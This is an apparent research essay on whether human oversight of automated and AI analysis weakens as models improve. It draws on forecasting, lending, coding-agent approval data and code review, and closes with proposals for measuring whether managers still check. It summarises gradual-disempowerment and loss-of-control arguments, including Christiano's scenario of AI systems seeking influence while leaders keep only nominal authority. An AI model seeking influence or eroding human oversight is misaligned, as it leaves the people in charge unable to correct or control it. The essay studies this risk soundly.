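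Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Missed errors are therefore most likely when a system is consistently reliable and the person supervising it is busy with something else. Managers often work under these conditions. The hotel managers who left prices alone for weeks had guests to look after, and the British retailer's forecasters each had thousands of forecasts.

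Researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the monitoring themselves.

People abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, but overlooked errors in the flight simulation. The likely reason is that Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every forecast, while people in the flight simulation had to notice the failures themselves. Someone who has stopped checking sees few errors and so has little reason to start again. A manager who approves a strategy analysis may never learn the correct answer.

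### Errors in AI-written business analysis

Researchers have begun to run similar tests with language models. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments with erroneous AI output, including one in which an AI-generated customer profile for product research included an invented answer to a question it had no data on. Such tests are useful only if the errors are believable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan, used errors that an AI might make by misreading a task or overgeneralizing. The errors were not obvious, so participants had to evaluate the plan to find them.

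Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied business analysis directly. They used flaws that a language model had made by itself, which they had identified beforehand, rather than planting errors. Ten marketing and sales professionals read eight analyses of a television company's sales, written in plain language with the code hidden. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants first restated the method in their own words, then listed its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three participants who did best earned a $6 bonus.

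The ten participants did poorly, even though they knew there were errors to find. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and each participant missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. In one analysis, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, and half of the participants noticed that it had tested only $1,000. Most participants also missed that an explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

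Participants were better at noticing bad logic than at noticing omissions. AI reviewers can have the same weakness. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A company could use AI to check AI, but a manager who relied on it would still need to ask what the analysis had left out.

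Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so these results give *h* but not *f*. A system that objected to every sentence would catch all 100 errors but be useless. The survey of marketing professionals also doesn't show how often they would have objected to a sound analysis. Some of their criticisms were mistaken, such as a complaint that a model should be tested on more data than was used to build it.

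### Explanations, bonuses and independent judgments

Showing loan evaluators the factors behind a recommendation made their overrides more selective, but the marketing survey suggests that explanations don't always have this effect. Virk and Liu made sure that each explanation described the analysis faithfully, so participants could have found the flaws by reading it, but they still missed many. Earlier research that Virk and Liu cite found that explanations make people rely on AI more, even when the explanations are wrong.

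In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 other professionals new analyses in numbered steps, and half of the professionals also saw two alternatives to each step. With steps alone, eight out of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five out of ten in the original survey. If the format made no difference, an improvement at least that large would still have about a 9% chance of occurring. With steps and alternatives, only four out of nine noticed. On other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but the alternatives didn't point to those flaws. Clear steps probably help people notice simple mistakes, while technical alternatives may encourage some people to think harder and overwhelm others.

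Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which keeps their judgment more independent. In the study with 288 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw the model's forecast first ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average. The gap was 19 percentiles for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's and had to choose between the fixed model and their own forecasts. But the model was the better forecaster, so the people who stayed closer to it were more accurate. An independent first estimate gives a manager a chance to notice a disagreement, but the manager still has to work out which estimate is right.

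There is less evidence about accountability. The recruiters and the marketing professionals could earn bonuses for good checking and still missed a lot, but neither experiment varied the bonus, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it. Participants also didn't have to defend their approvals to a superior. Making managers sign for each recommendation might lead them to check more carefully, or to follow the model because that is easier to defend.

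### How far the results carry over to organizations

The recruiters worked for only an hour, and the flight simulation took two hours in total. If people can become complacent that quickly, years of approving good recommendations could well make them more so. But a manager also has years to learn where a system tends to fail, while the recruiters had only eight practice applications with the AI.

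Errors were also much more common than in a good business system, with the recruiters' imperfect AIs wrong on 15% or 25% of applications. The marketing professionals knew that they were looking for flaws. A manager who has no warning, and whose system makes one serious error in 500 recommendations, would probably catch a smaller share of errors. The marketing analyses came from Llama 3.1, which is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may not be any easier to spot.

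The experiments are unfair to people in that they leave no room for private information. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants the same data as the model, which makes for a clean comparison, and the recruiters couldn't phone an applicant or a former employer. Buyers who knew which new car parts were selling did much better against their company's tool than Dietvorst's participants did against a model.

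Recruiters stood to lose only part of a $20 bonus, and they lost the same amount for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. In a company, a manager probably faces worse consequences for wrongly overruling the model than for wrongly following it.

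## What happened to human corrections as models improved

American weather forecasters already faced that imbalance in the 1970s. Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division in the National Weather Service's Western Region, wrote in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster who departed from the computer's guidance was usually criticized when wrong and seldom praised when right. Weather forecasting also has the longest record of people correcting a model that kept improving, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim that human control fades gradually.

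### A warning from 1977

The forecasters' guidance came from a computer model of the atmosphere. A statistical method called Model Output Statistics (MOS) turned the model's output into local figures, such as tomorrow's high or chance of rain in Chicago. A forecaster looked at those figures, changed them or left them alone, and issued the official forecast.

In an early and clear description of ratification, Snellman wrote that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology, and that many did. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

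Snellman's evidence did not fully support his metaphor. The national center's 30-hour charts had improved greatly after computer guidance arrived in the late 1950s, but they stopped improving after 1969. He suspected this was partly because the guidance had stopped getting better and partly because forecasters were so impressed by it that they had begun to contribute less. Accuracy scores alone can't separate these two causes.

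In December 1975, the Western Region began sending its forecast offices a weekly ranking of how much their rain forecasts had improved on MOS. That winter the forecasters issued the region's best rain forecasts up to then, and their lead over MOS in the later forecast periods was the largest on record. This was only one winter, with no comparison group, and Snellman was defending his own program. But if the ranking did cause the improvement, the forecasters had still been able to correct MOS and had lacked a reason to. Zara's franchise managers also responded once they had a figure to compare themselves with, but by following the model more.

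Snellman also found that the official scores did not reflect some of the most useful corrections. In 1976, forecasters at seven offices correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud dropped below 1,000 feet at an airport, compared with 11% for MOS. The two sets of forecasts received about equal scores under the Weather Service's procedure, even though low cloud matters a great deal to pilots.

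### Four decades of weather scores

The forecasters' lead lasted for years. The *National Weather Service public forecast verification summary, April 1978 to March 1982* (1983) found that local forecasters' average lead over the central guidance in temperature accuracy was the same as in the previous four years.

Over a longer period, the guidance gained on local forecasters. Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004), in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, compared the two at 80 US stations from 1966 to 2004. Local forecasters took 20 years to make their second-day forecasts as good as their first-day forecasts had been, while the guidance made the same gain in about 10 years. At the end of the period, local forecasters were still more accurate on daytime highs but had almost no advantage on summer overnight lows. In some seasons late in the period, the guidance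 was better at predicting rain on the second day.

Forecasters' advantage over individual models mostly disappeared when the models' forecasts were averaged. In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright averaged the MOS forecasts from four models. At 30 stations between July and early November 2003, the forecasters' temperatures were off by 2.35°F on average. The four MOS forecasts were off by between 2.56°F and 2.68°F, but their average was off by only 2.29°F. The average was also more accurate on days when the temperature had jumped or dropped by 10°F, when a person might be expected to help most (off by 3.48°F, against 3.64°F for the forecasters). The forecasters were still slightly more accurate on the first day's high.

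So forecasters could beat every model they consulted and still lose to a calculation that took no skill. Whether people add value to a model depends on the model, and an organization that keeps comparing its staff with last decade's system will keep finding that its staff add value.

*The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) reported that by 2007 the guidance was close to the local forecasters in accuracy for the first two days. In a separate study of the western United States, the guidance had smaller errors than the forecasters four to seven days ahead. But Ruth and colleagues also reported that in the warm season of 2007, the guidance had unusually large errors in its first-night lows, probably because the underlying model mishandled heat from the ground. The local forecasts didn't appear to suffer.

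That episode comes close to testing whether people correct more when the model gets worse, which an override rate can't show. These forecasters apparently did. It may have helped that they already knew about the fault, since correcting a known fault is easier than discovering a new one.

The Weather Prediction Center, which prepares national forecasts, has the best recent figures. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) rates its forecasts of an inch or more of rain in a day by threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of the event divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. The main American global model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, and the center's forecasters scored higher throughout. At its rate of progress, the model would have needed about 13 more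 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 level. An earlier study had put the lag at 14 years in 2001, so the forecasters had improved almost as fast as the model, largely by using it.

But Novak and colleagues found that the forecasters had no lead over the best automated guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their usual biases. The two were about equal for rain, and the automated forecast was significantly better for daytime highs five to seven days ahead.

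| Period | What people forecast | How they compared with the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Weather in general (Snellman's rough estimate) | About 10% better |
| 1978–82 | Temperature | Same lead as in the previous four years |
| 1993–2012 | An inch or more of rain the next day | 20–40% better than two American models |
| 2003 | Temperature | Errors 8% smaller than the best single MOS, 3% larger than the average of four |
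| 2007–12 | Daytime highs, 3–7 days ahead | Errors 4–5% smaller than the newer MOS |
| 2011–12 | Rain and daytime highs | No better than the best automated guidance |

The rows use different measures and different forecasters, so they don't form a single series. None of them measures how often forecasters overrode the model. A forecaster who changes every temperature by one degree could get the same score as one who changes a few by ten. The scores show that human corrections became less valuable, but not whether forecasters checked less.

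Some evidence suggests that the corrections stayed selective. When the center's forecasters changed a MOS temperature by more than 8°F, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%, compared with about 5% for the frequent small changes. Large changes were also more reliable than small ones at the British manufacturers. Weather forecasters have an advantage over most managers here, because they learn the right answer within days.

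The Weather Service has since changed the forecast that its forecasters start from. UCAR, a consortium of universities that trains forecasters, describes the National Blend of Models as a common starting point for all the local offices, built from a combination of models. This should keep forecasters from doing worse than a simple average of models. It also means that a forecaster who makes no changes issues the blend, the habit that worried Snellman.

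### Planners who kept changing forecasts

Demand planners have shown no comparable decline. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) is a case study of one drug company over 15 years. Its managers believed they used their forecasting system extensively, but they produced most of their forecasts by overriding it. They kept doing so even though the overrides took a lot of management time and often made the forecasts less accurate.

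Snellman would have expected these planners to give up and pass on the system's numbers. They may have kept changing the forecasts partly because that was the purpose of their meetings. A weather forecaster who accepts the guidance still has to write and issue a forecast, but planners who accept every number have little left to do in a meeting. The planners' system was mediocre, so Fildes and Goodwin's study doesn't show what they would have done with a far more accurate one.

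The 5% override rate with machine learning at the large European retailer doesn't show whether people correct better models less often, because the earlier rates come from other firms, and the firms and their workloads were too different to compare. A company that replaced its old system with machine learning could answer that question by publishing its planners' override rates from before and after the change.

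### Loans that no officer sees

In consumer lending, the main change was which decisions reached a person. Fair, Isaac and Company sold the first American credit scoring system in 1958. Once a bank sets a cut-off score, it can decide applications without a loan officer. This was most attractive for credit cards and other small loans, where an officer's time could cost more than a better decision would earn. Mortgage lending changed more slowly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced their automated underwriting systems in 1995, and underwriters still make the final decision on most of those loans.

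Removing human review distorts the override rate, as it did for the planners in the earlier example whose company automated their easiest forecasts. Suppose a typical lender in the 2018 and 2019 mortgage data began to automatically approve the 936 of every 1,000 applications that the system accepts, and sent only the other 64 to underwriters. The underwriters would reverse 25 of those, so the override rate would rise from 9% to 39%, even though people would be changing only 2.5% of all decisions. If the lender also automated the rejections, it would have no override rate to report.

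The 65 cases in which lenders denied an accepted application would have disappeared even if no underwriter had become more trusting or less careful. Some of those denials came from checks on income or property values, and lenders would have to automate those checks or do without them.

Removing people from decisions isn't always permanent. The Chinese lender brought its loan officers back, but its managers could easily see the problem because the business had almost stopped growing. They might not have responded the same way to a slow decline in the quality of automated decisions.

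### Approving a coding agent's actions

With coding agents, the same sequence took months. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval.

Anthropic published data on these choices in February 2026. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of its turns, while people who had used it around ten times did so in 5%.

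The two trends are consistent because someone who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which quotes Anthropic's findings, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and intervening only when needed. A company would mistake this change in method for an end to supervision if it counted only refusals, or for an increase in supervision if it counted only interruptions.

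The data don't show whether the interruptions caught the right mistakes. They also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automation from the start. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that some users may simply have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

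Anthropic's staff intervened less as Claude Code improved. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that between August and December the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Whether that drop was too large depends on how many failures remained. Failures would have fallen by a quarter if success rose from 20% to 40%, but by two-thirds if it rose from 40% to 80%.

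Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct test of how well people check permission requests. In the study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at one point in each session a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% among those who had seen few requests and about 5% among those who had seen 50 or more. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands.

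Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session resembles what happens in forecast meetings, where tired planners approve the last products with little scrutiny.

The human check would also have added little to the automated one. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall catch rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so people and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands.

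In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Plans come up less often, and users probably have opinions about them, whereas requests to run routine commands mostly just interrupt their work. Users may also reject a plan that has no errors because they want something different. But these figures suggest that people who have almost stopped checking an AI's individual actions may still exercise real authority over what it sets out to do.

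Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers that month, so new sessions on those plans normally have no individual approvals to count. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Snellman objected to a similar division of labor in 1977, comparing it to expecting an athlete to perform in the decisive games without ever practicing. The testers' 13.6% suggests that approving routine requests didn't give people much practice either.

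### A company that doubled its output

On software teams, a colleague usually reviews a proposed code change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and about 196,000 changes. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told the developers to double their output with AI within twelve months, and they did it in ten. The share of changes that the company labeled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

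| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes rose faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it now made 310. If the earlier review rates also describe early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

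Comparisons by He and colleagues suggest that human review became thinner because of workload rather than growing trust in AI. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers had twice as many changes each, and they approved most of the extra ones without comment. They may have read some of these carefully first, but the records can't show that.

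The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary or that the AI reviewers were an adequate replacement. However, developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. The measure misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain, and it could miss more defects as fewer people read the code. He et al. say they can't rule out such costs. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

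Open-source projects show a more uneven decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organizations that develop AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it.

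The review rate fell below 30% for the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Comparing this with the usual 80% would exaggerate the effect of AI, because other people reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes even in early 2024.

### Several trends

Human corrections have followed different courses as models improved. The planners kept their habits through years of poor results. Weather forecasters continued to make useful corrections, but these eventually stopped improving on the best guidance. Lenders and Anthropic removed people from routine decisions. The clearest sign that people may be losing control while keeping the right to decide comes from the software company, where they still approved most changes but commented on a much smaller share of them.

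Workload per person explains more of this than model accuracy does. A Weather Service office had roughly the same cities to forecast each day in 2004 as in 1974, so better guidance did not give its forecasters more to check. The software company's AI tools improved the work but also multiplied it, and within a year its reviewers did not have enough time to check it all. The British retailer's four forecasters had had too much to check since long before then.

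The speed of the change also affects who can notice it. Snellman had several years of scores in which to spot a decline and start a program to reverse it. At the software company, automated review overtook human review within months of the new target, while changes per developer, the metric the company had chosen to track, went up.

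## What the record predicts for organizations that rely on AI analysis

Nobody at the software company decided that people should check less. Its technology chief asked for twice the output, and thinner review followed. According to one argument about AI, many organizations will lose control of their decisions in a similarly unplanned way:

1. As AI analysis improves, people change its recommendations less often.
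2. People who rarely find anything to change have less reason to check, and they get less practice at it.
3. Organizations then penalize the checking that remains, cut the time for it or remove it.
4. The people in charge keep the formal right to decide, but real authority moves elsewhere.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about whole societies, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed human labor and thinking. As AI replaces both, they expect the pressure to serve people to weaken, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Inside companies, they expect competition to drive the change, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight would lose ground to rivals that give AI more control. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so those skills could decline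 before AI is ready to take over. In the future government they describe, politicians "ostensibly" make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave another reason to expect a loss of control. He argued that machine learning will most improve the pursuit of goals that people can measure quickly, because trial and error works well for them. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and discouraging complaints may be easier for a system that optimizes the reported figure. Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and choose better measures, but he expects the fixes to eventually become too complex for human reasoning. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.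 He also describes a more abrupt failure, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and leaders with "nominal authority" find that their institutions ignore them.

Company records can't test claims about the fate of societies, but they can test whether the four steps happen inside organizations.

### Overrides become rarer: mixed

The clearest evidence that people override AI less often when it is better comes from coding agents. Anthropic's staff intervened less often as their agent improved. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also overrode a perfect AI less often than a flawed one.

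The drug company whose planners overrode most forecasts for 15 years is the main counterexample, although its system was mediocre throughout. Comparisons between companies are inconclusive because their workloads differ so much. The weather scores don't count overrides.

Even strong evidence for this step would not show that anyone was losing control, because fewer overrides are warranted as a model improves.

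### Checking weakens: supported for effort, untested for skill

The professional testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught fewer of the dangerous ones after seeing many requests, and people in the flight simulation missed more failures when the automation behaved consistently. But recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent as long on each application as recruiters with no AI.

These sessions were too short for anyone to lose a skill. To measure skill loss, a company would have to give its staff the same unaided test before and after several years of using a model. None of the forecasting, pricing or lending studies did this. For two decades, the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters improved almost as fast as their main model, so relying on a model doesn't automatically make people worse, at least when they soon learn the right answer.

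A test of existing staff could also miss the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An experienced planner may still forecast well without help, but the company may have stopped training anyone to replace that planner.

### Organizations discourage or remove checking: supported

US bank supervisors treated frequent overrides as a warning sign, and Snellman's weather forecasters got more criticism for a bad departure from the guidance than praise for a good one. Lenders stopped sending many small loans to an officer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

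However, checking usually stopped because of cost and workload, not because people had stopped finding errors. When the volume of changes overwhelmed reviewers at the software company, they were still commenting slightly more on AI-written changes than on similar human-written ones. Checking can therefore disappear while it is still useful, which makes the argument more worrying than the numbered version suggests.

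The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker. Mortgage lenders still differ widely in how much they automate. The car-parts retailer's overrides cost it 5.77% of profit. At a 10% profit margin, that would be about 0.6% of sales, a loss a company can survive for years. Competition could work faster if AI makes the gap between companies much larger, as it might in software, where developers doubled their output in ten months.

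### Real authority moves: supported, but mostly toward other people

When a bank adopts a cut-off score, its loan officers lose control of individual loans to the managers who choose the cut-off. Zara's headquarters chose revenue as the objective and then found ways to make country managers follow it. In the SCHUFA case, control had moved to a credit agency outside the bank. In each case, the right to decide stayed where it was, but real authority moved from people close to the decision to people who designed or configured the model.

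Nobody has tested whether people can lose real authority altogether, because the older models optimized whatever objective people gave them. Language models come closer to a test, since Park showed that a vendor can reorder a model's priorities, although people still run the vendor.

### The case for letting go

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of self-described rough notes objecting to the work of Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about where power goes. It argues that AI would not disempower everyone unless it was misaligned, meaning that its aims diverged from what people wanted. Most people would lose their power, but the owners of capital, the heads of AI companies and the leaders of states would keep theirs, because they could ask truthful AI advisers for warnings and are few enough to coordinate. The notes put the chance that well-aligned AI leaves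 everyone powerless at roughly a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

The business equivalent is a chief executive who gains control through AI while the department heads lose it, which fits the record well. But the executive's control depends on knowing that the AI advisers are truthful, and that is as hard for the executive to judge as it is for any other manager with a capable subordinate.

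Handing decisions to AI may not be bad. If the AI is aligned and more competent than people, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The record supports this more than people who worry about oversight tend to acknowledge, because managers mostly intervened too much. The car-parts buyers lowered profit, the recruiters lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%, and car loans based on a simple regression equation were more profitable than those made by experienced underwriters. For routine decisions with a sound model, fewer overrides would usually have improved results.

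However, those studies judged decisions by the organization's own objective while the model worked, so they support more deference only in ordinary weeks.

If people lose control gradually, they may have time to respond, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to understand. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that gradual scenarios include feedback that reinforces the risks but none that slows them. In these scenarios, society moves toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas past technologies provoked conflict, organized resistance and reversals.

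The record includes some reversals. The Chinese lender hired loan officers again, Snellman's region began ranking its forecast offices, and European judges decided that a credit score could itself be the decision. But each reversal followed a visible signal: a business that had almost stopped growing, years of accuracy scores, or an applicant who went to court. Where nobody measures the quality of decisions, gradual change gives people more time to respond but no reason to do so. Christiano adds that an organization that quickly fixes every small failure may never have the medium-sized failure that would make it prepare for a large one.

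### Where older models are a poor guide

A demand forecasting system predicts only one quantity every week, and the sales figures show how far off each prediction was. A current AI system can also decide which question matters, choose which options to consider, write the case for one of them and review another system's work.

Suppose an AI narrows 40 possible acquisitions to three and recommends the first, but the board buys the second. The log records an override, yet the board never considered the other 37 companies. If the best purchase was among them, the board could not have found it by scrutinizing the final three. Beer saw in 1965 that an analyst could settle a decision by framing it. Human analysts took weeks to do this and could be questioned informally, whereas an AI can frame every decision in the company.

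Analysis that comes with a written argument is in some ways harder to check than a bare forecast of 500 units, because the argument can persuade a planner. Written reasons helped the loan evaluators find errors, but the marketing professionals read the full method and still missed important omissions.

AI reviewers help less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first system. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 errors, and a second AI that also catches 90% reviews its work. About one error would get past both if their misses were independent, but six would if the second AI missed six of the same ten. Similarly, if a manager and their staff all consult the same AI before forming a view, their agreement with its recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

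These differences all strengthen the prediction that people will lose real authority, but other differences weaken it. For example, a planner can tell a language model that a large customer is about to close, and the model can include the closure in its forecast. The planner then has as much influence as before without needing to override anything.

AI can also make checking easier, by tracing a figure to its source or building the case against a proposal. In the worked example based on Aghion and Tirole, the principal with the better agent was informed 19% of the time. If AI halved the cost of investigating, the principal would be informed 38% of the time, and the override rate would rise from 3.8% to 7.7%. Better AI could therefore increase overrides, as long as the tool used for checking doesn't repeat the original analysis's error.

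Organizations also make few strategic decisions. The British retailer's forecasters had seconds for each number, but a board can spend a day on one acquisition. The older records don't show whether it will use that day to test the analysis, which remains an open question.

### Predictions by type of decision

The predictions below are for organizations that adopt capable AI for analysis and keep people formally in charge. Each could turn out to be wrong within a few years.

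| Type of decision | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, with quick feedback, such as stock orders | People change a shrinking share of all decisions, and average results hold steady or improve | People change as large a share as before, or results worsen for a year before anyone responds |
| Rare and strategic, such as acquisitions | Managers still reject some proposals, but they choose mainly among the AI's options and miss serious omissions | Managers find planted omissions in AI analysis as often as in human analysis, and often choose options the AI didn't supply |
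| Goal-setting, such as how much risk to accept | People reject the AI's goals more often than its analyses, but goals without a measure lose influence over decisions | Outside judges find that decisions serve the unmeasured goals as well as they did before |

For frequent decisions, overrides will probably fall mostly because companies stop showing routine cases to people, so the override rate on the remaining cases could rise. Companies will probably bring people back when growth or profit visibly suffers.

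The prediction about strategic decisions is the least certain, because theory supports opposite predictions. Aghion and Tirole's formula implies more checking of an acquisition than of a milk order, because the stakes are higher. But slow feedback makes it hard to learn where the AI fails, and omissions are hard to spot in a persuasive document. If boards reliably catch planted omissions, the stakes matter more than the slow feedback, and the argument for gradual loss of control is weakest for strategic decisions, where people fear that loss most.

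Programmers rejected a coding agent's plans far more often than its requests for permission, so people will probably keep rejecting goals they dislike. But that doesn't protect goals that nobody measures. Suppose a company wants to cut purchasing costs and treat small suppliers fairly. The AI reports costs every day, but nobody measures fairness. Even if managers never vote to drop fairness, each month's recommendations can trade away a little more of it.

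### Testing whether people still check

The most informative test is to plant errors and measure both *h* and *f*, the shares of wrong and right recommendations that people change. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from ordinary variation. The standard theory of such tasks combines the two shares into one measure of how well someone tells wrong recommendations from right ones:

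d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell them apart. Of the two firms that both overrode 5% of recommendations, Firm A has a d′ of about 3.1 and Firm B about 0.1. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% accurate AI come out at about 0.9.

Using *h* alone would be a mistake, because a good checker should catch fewer errors when errors are rare. Suppose a checker has a d′ of 2 and all mistakes cost the same. The standard theory gives these best results:

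| Recommendations that are wrong | Cost of missing an error, relative to a false alarm | Errors caught | Right recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Equal | 55% | 3% |
| 1% | Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 times | 84% | 16% |

The checker is equally able in all three rows. When errors are rare and a false alarm is as bad as a missed error, nearly every suspicion is a false alarm, so the checker should act only on the most glaring cases. A company that wants people to catch rare disasters has to accept many unnecessary objections without penalizing the staff who raise them. If it complains about a 16% false-alarm rate, its staff will probably catch only 10% of errors.

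The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong numbers, and somebody has to remove them before they do harm. A company needs about 40 planted errors before a change and 40 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%. It can easily plant that many in weekly orders. A board that makes ten major decisions a year would need four times as many fake proposals as real ones, so companies would have to pool their results or test their directors on reconstructed past cases.

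Weighting overrides by value shows whether managers ever change large decisions. If they change 50 of 999 orders worth €1,000 each and approve one €9 million investment without changes, their override rate is 5% by count but only 0.5% by value.

Companies can use approval times to identify reviews that were too short, but not to confirm that a review was careful. A manager who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes for a 3,000-word analysis, so approval after 90 seconds rules out a full reading. Approval after an hour may follow careful work or time spent away from the document. Companies should avoid setting a minimum time, since people can meet it by leaving the document open.

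Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes. This share is hard to measure because the records will usually show a human signature. To estimate the AI's influence, a company can periodically withhold its recommendation from randomly chosen managers until they have decided. If managers choose the AI's option 60% of the time without seeing it and 95% of the time after seeing it, the recommendation accounts for the 35-point difference. A large gap isn't necessarily bad, since the AI may be right, but it is alarming if managers also move toward recommendations with planted errors.

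Withholding the recommendation also gives managers practice at deciding without the AI. If the company acts on these unaided decisions in 5% of cases and they turn out 10% worse, it loses about 0.5% of the value at stake. It can avoid that loss by recording the unaided decision and then showing the manager the AI's advice before acting.

These measures suit cases where a person approves a finished recommendation. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways to oversee an AI agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in progress, and steering it beforehand through its task and permissions. It finds that all three are necessary and that each has limits. An organization that relies on steering can test it by changing a priority, such as the weight on fair treatment of suppliers, and checking whether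 the recommendations change. If they don't, the people who set the goals have formal authority but little influence over what the AI recommends.

### Rules that only require a human

Most organizations take none of these measurements, and many laws don't require them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the algorithmic fairness researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. He concluded that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. Requiring frequent overrides wouldn't help, since overrides often make decisions worse.

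Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both. Green still held the critique when Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quoted the remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The German bank customers followed advice more closely when a person was involved, and the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Both results illustrate the false security that worries Green. But people can oversee algorithms effectively in some cases. Car-parts buyers did much better than the tool on new products, and suppliers improved on a credit model when they knew opaque customers well.

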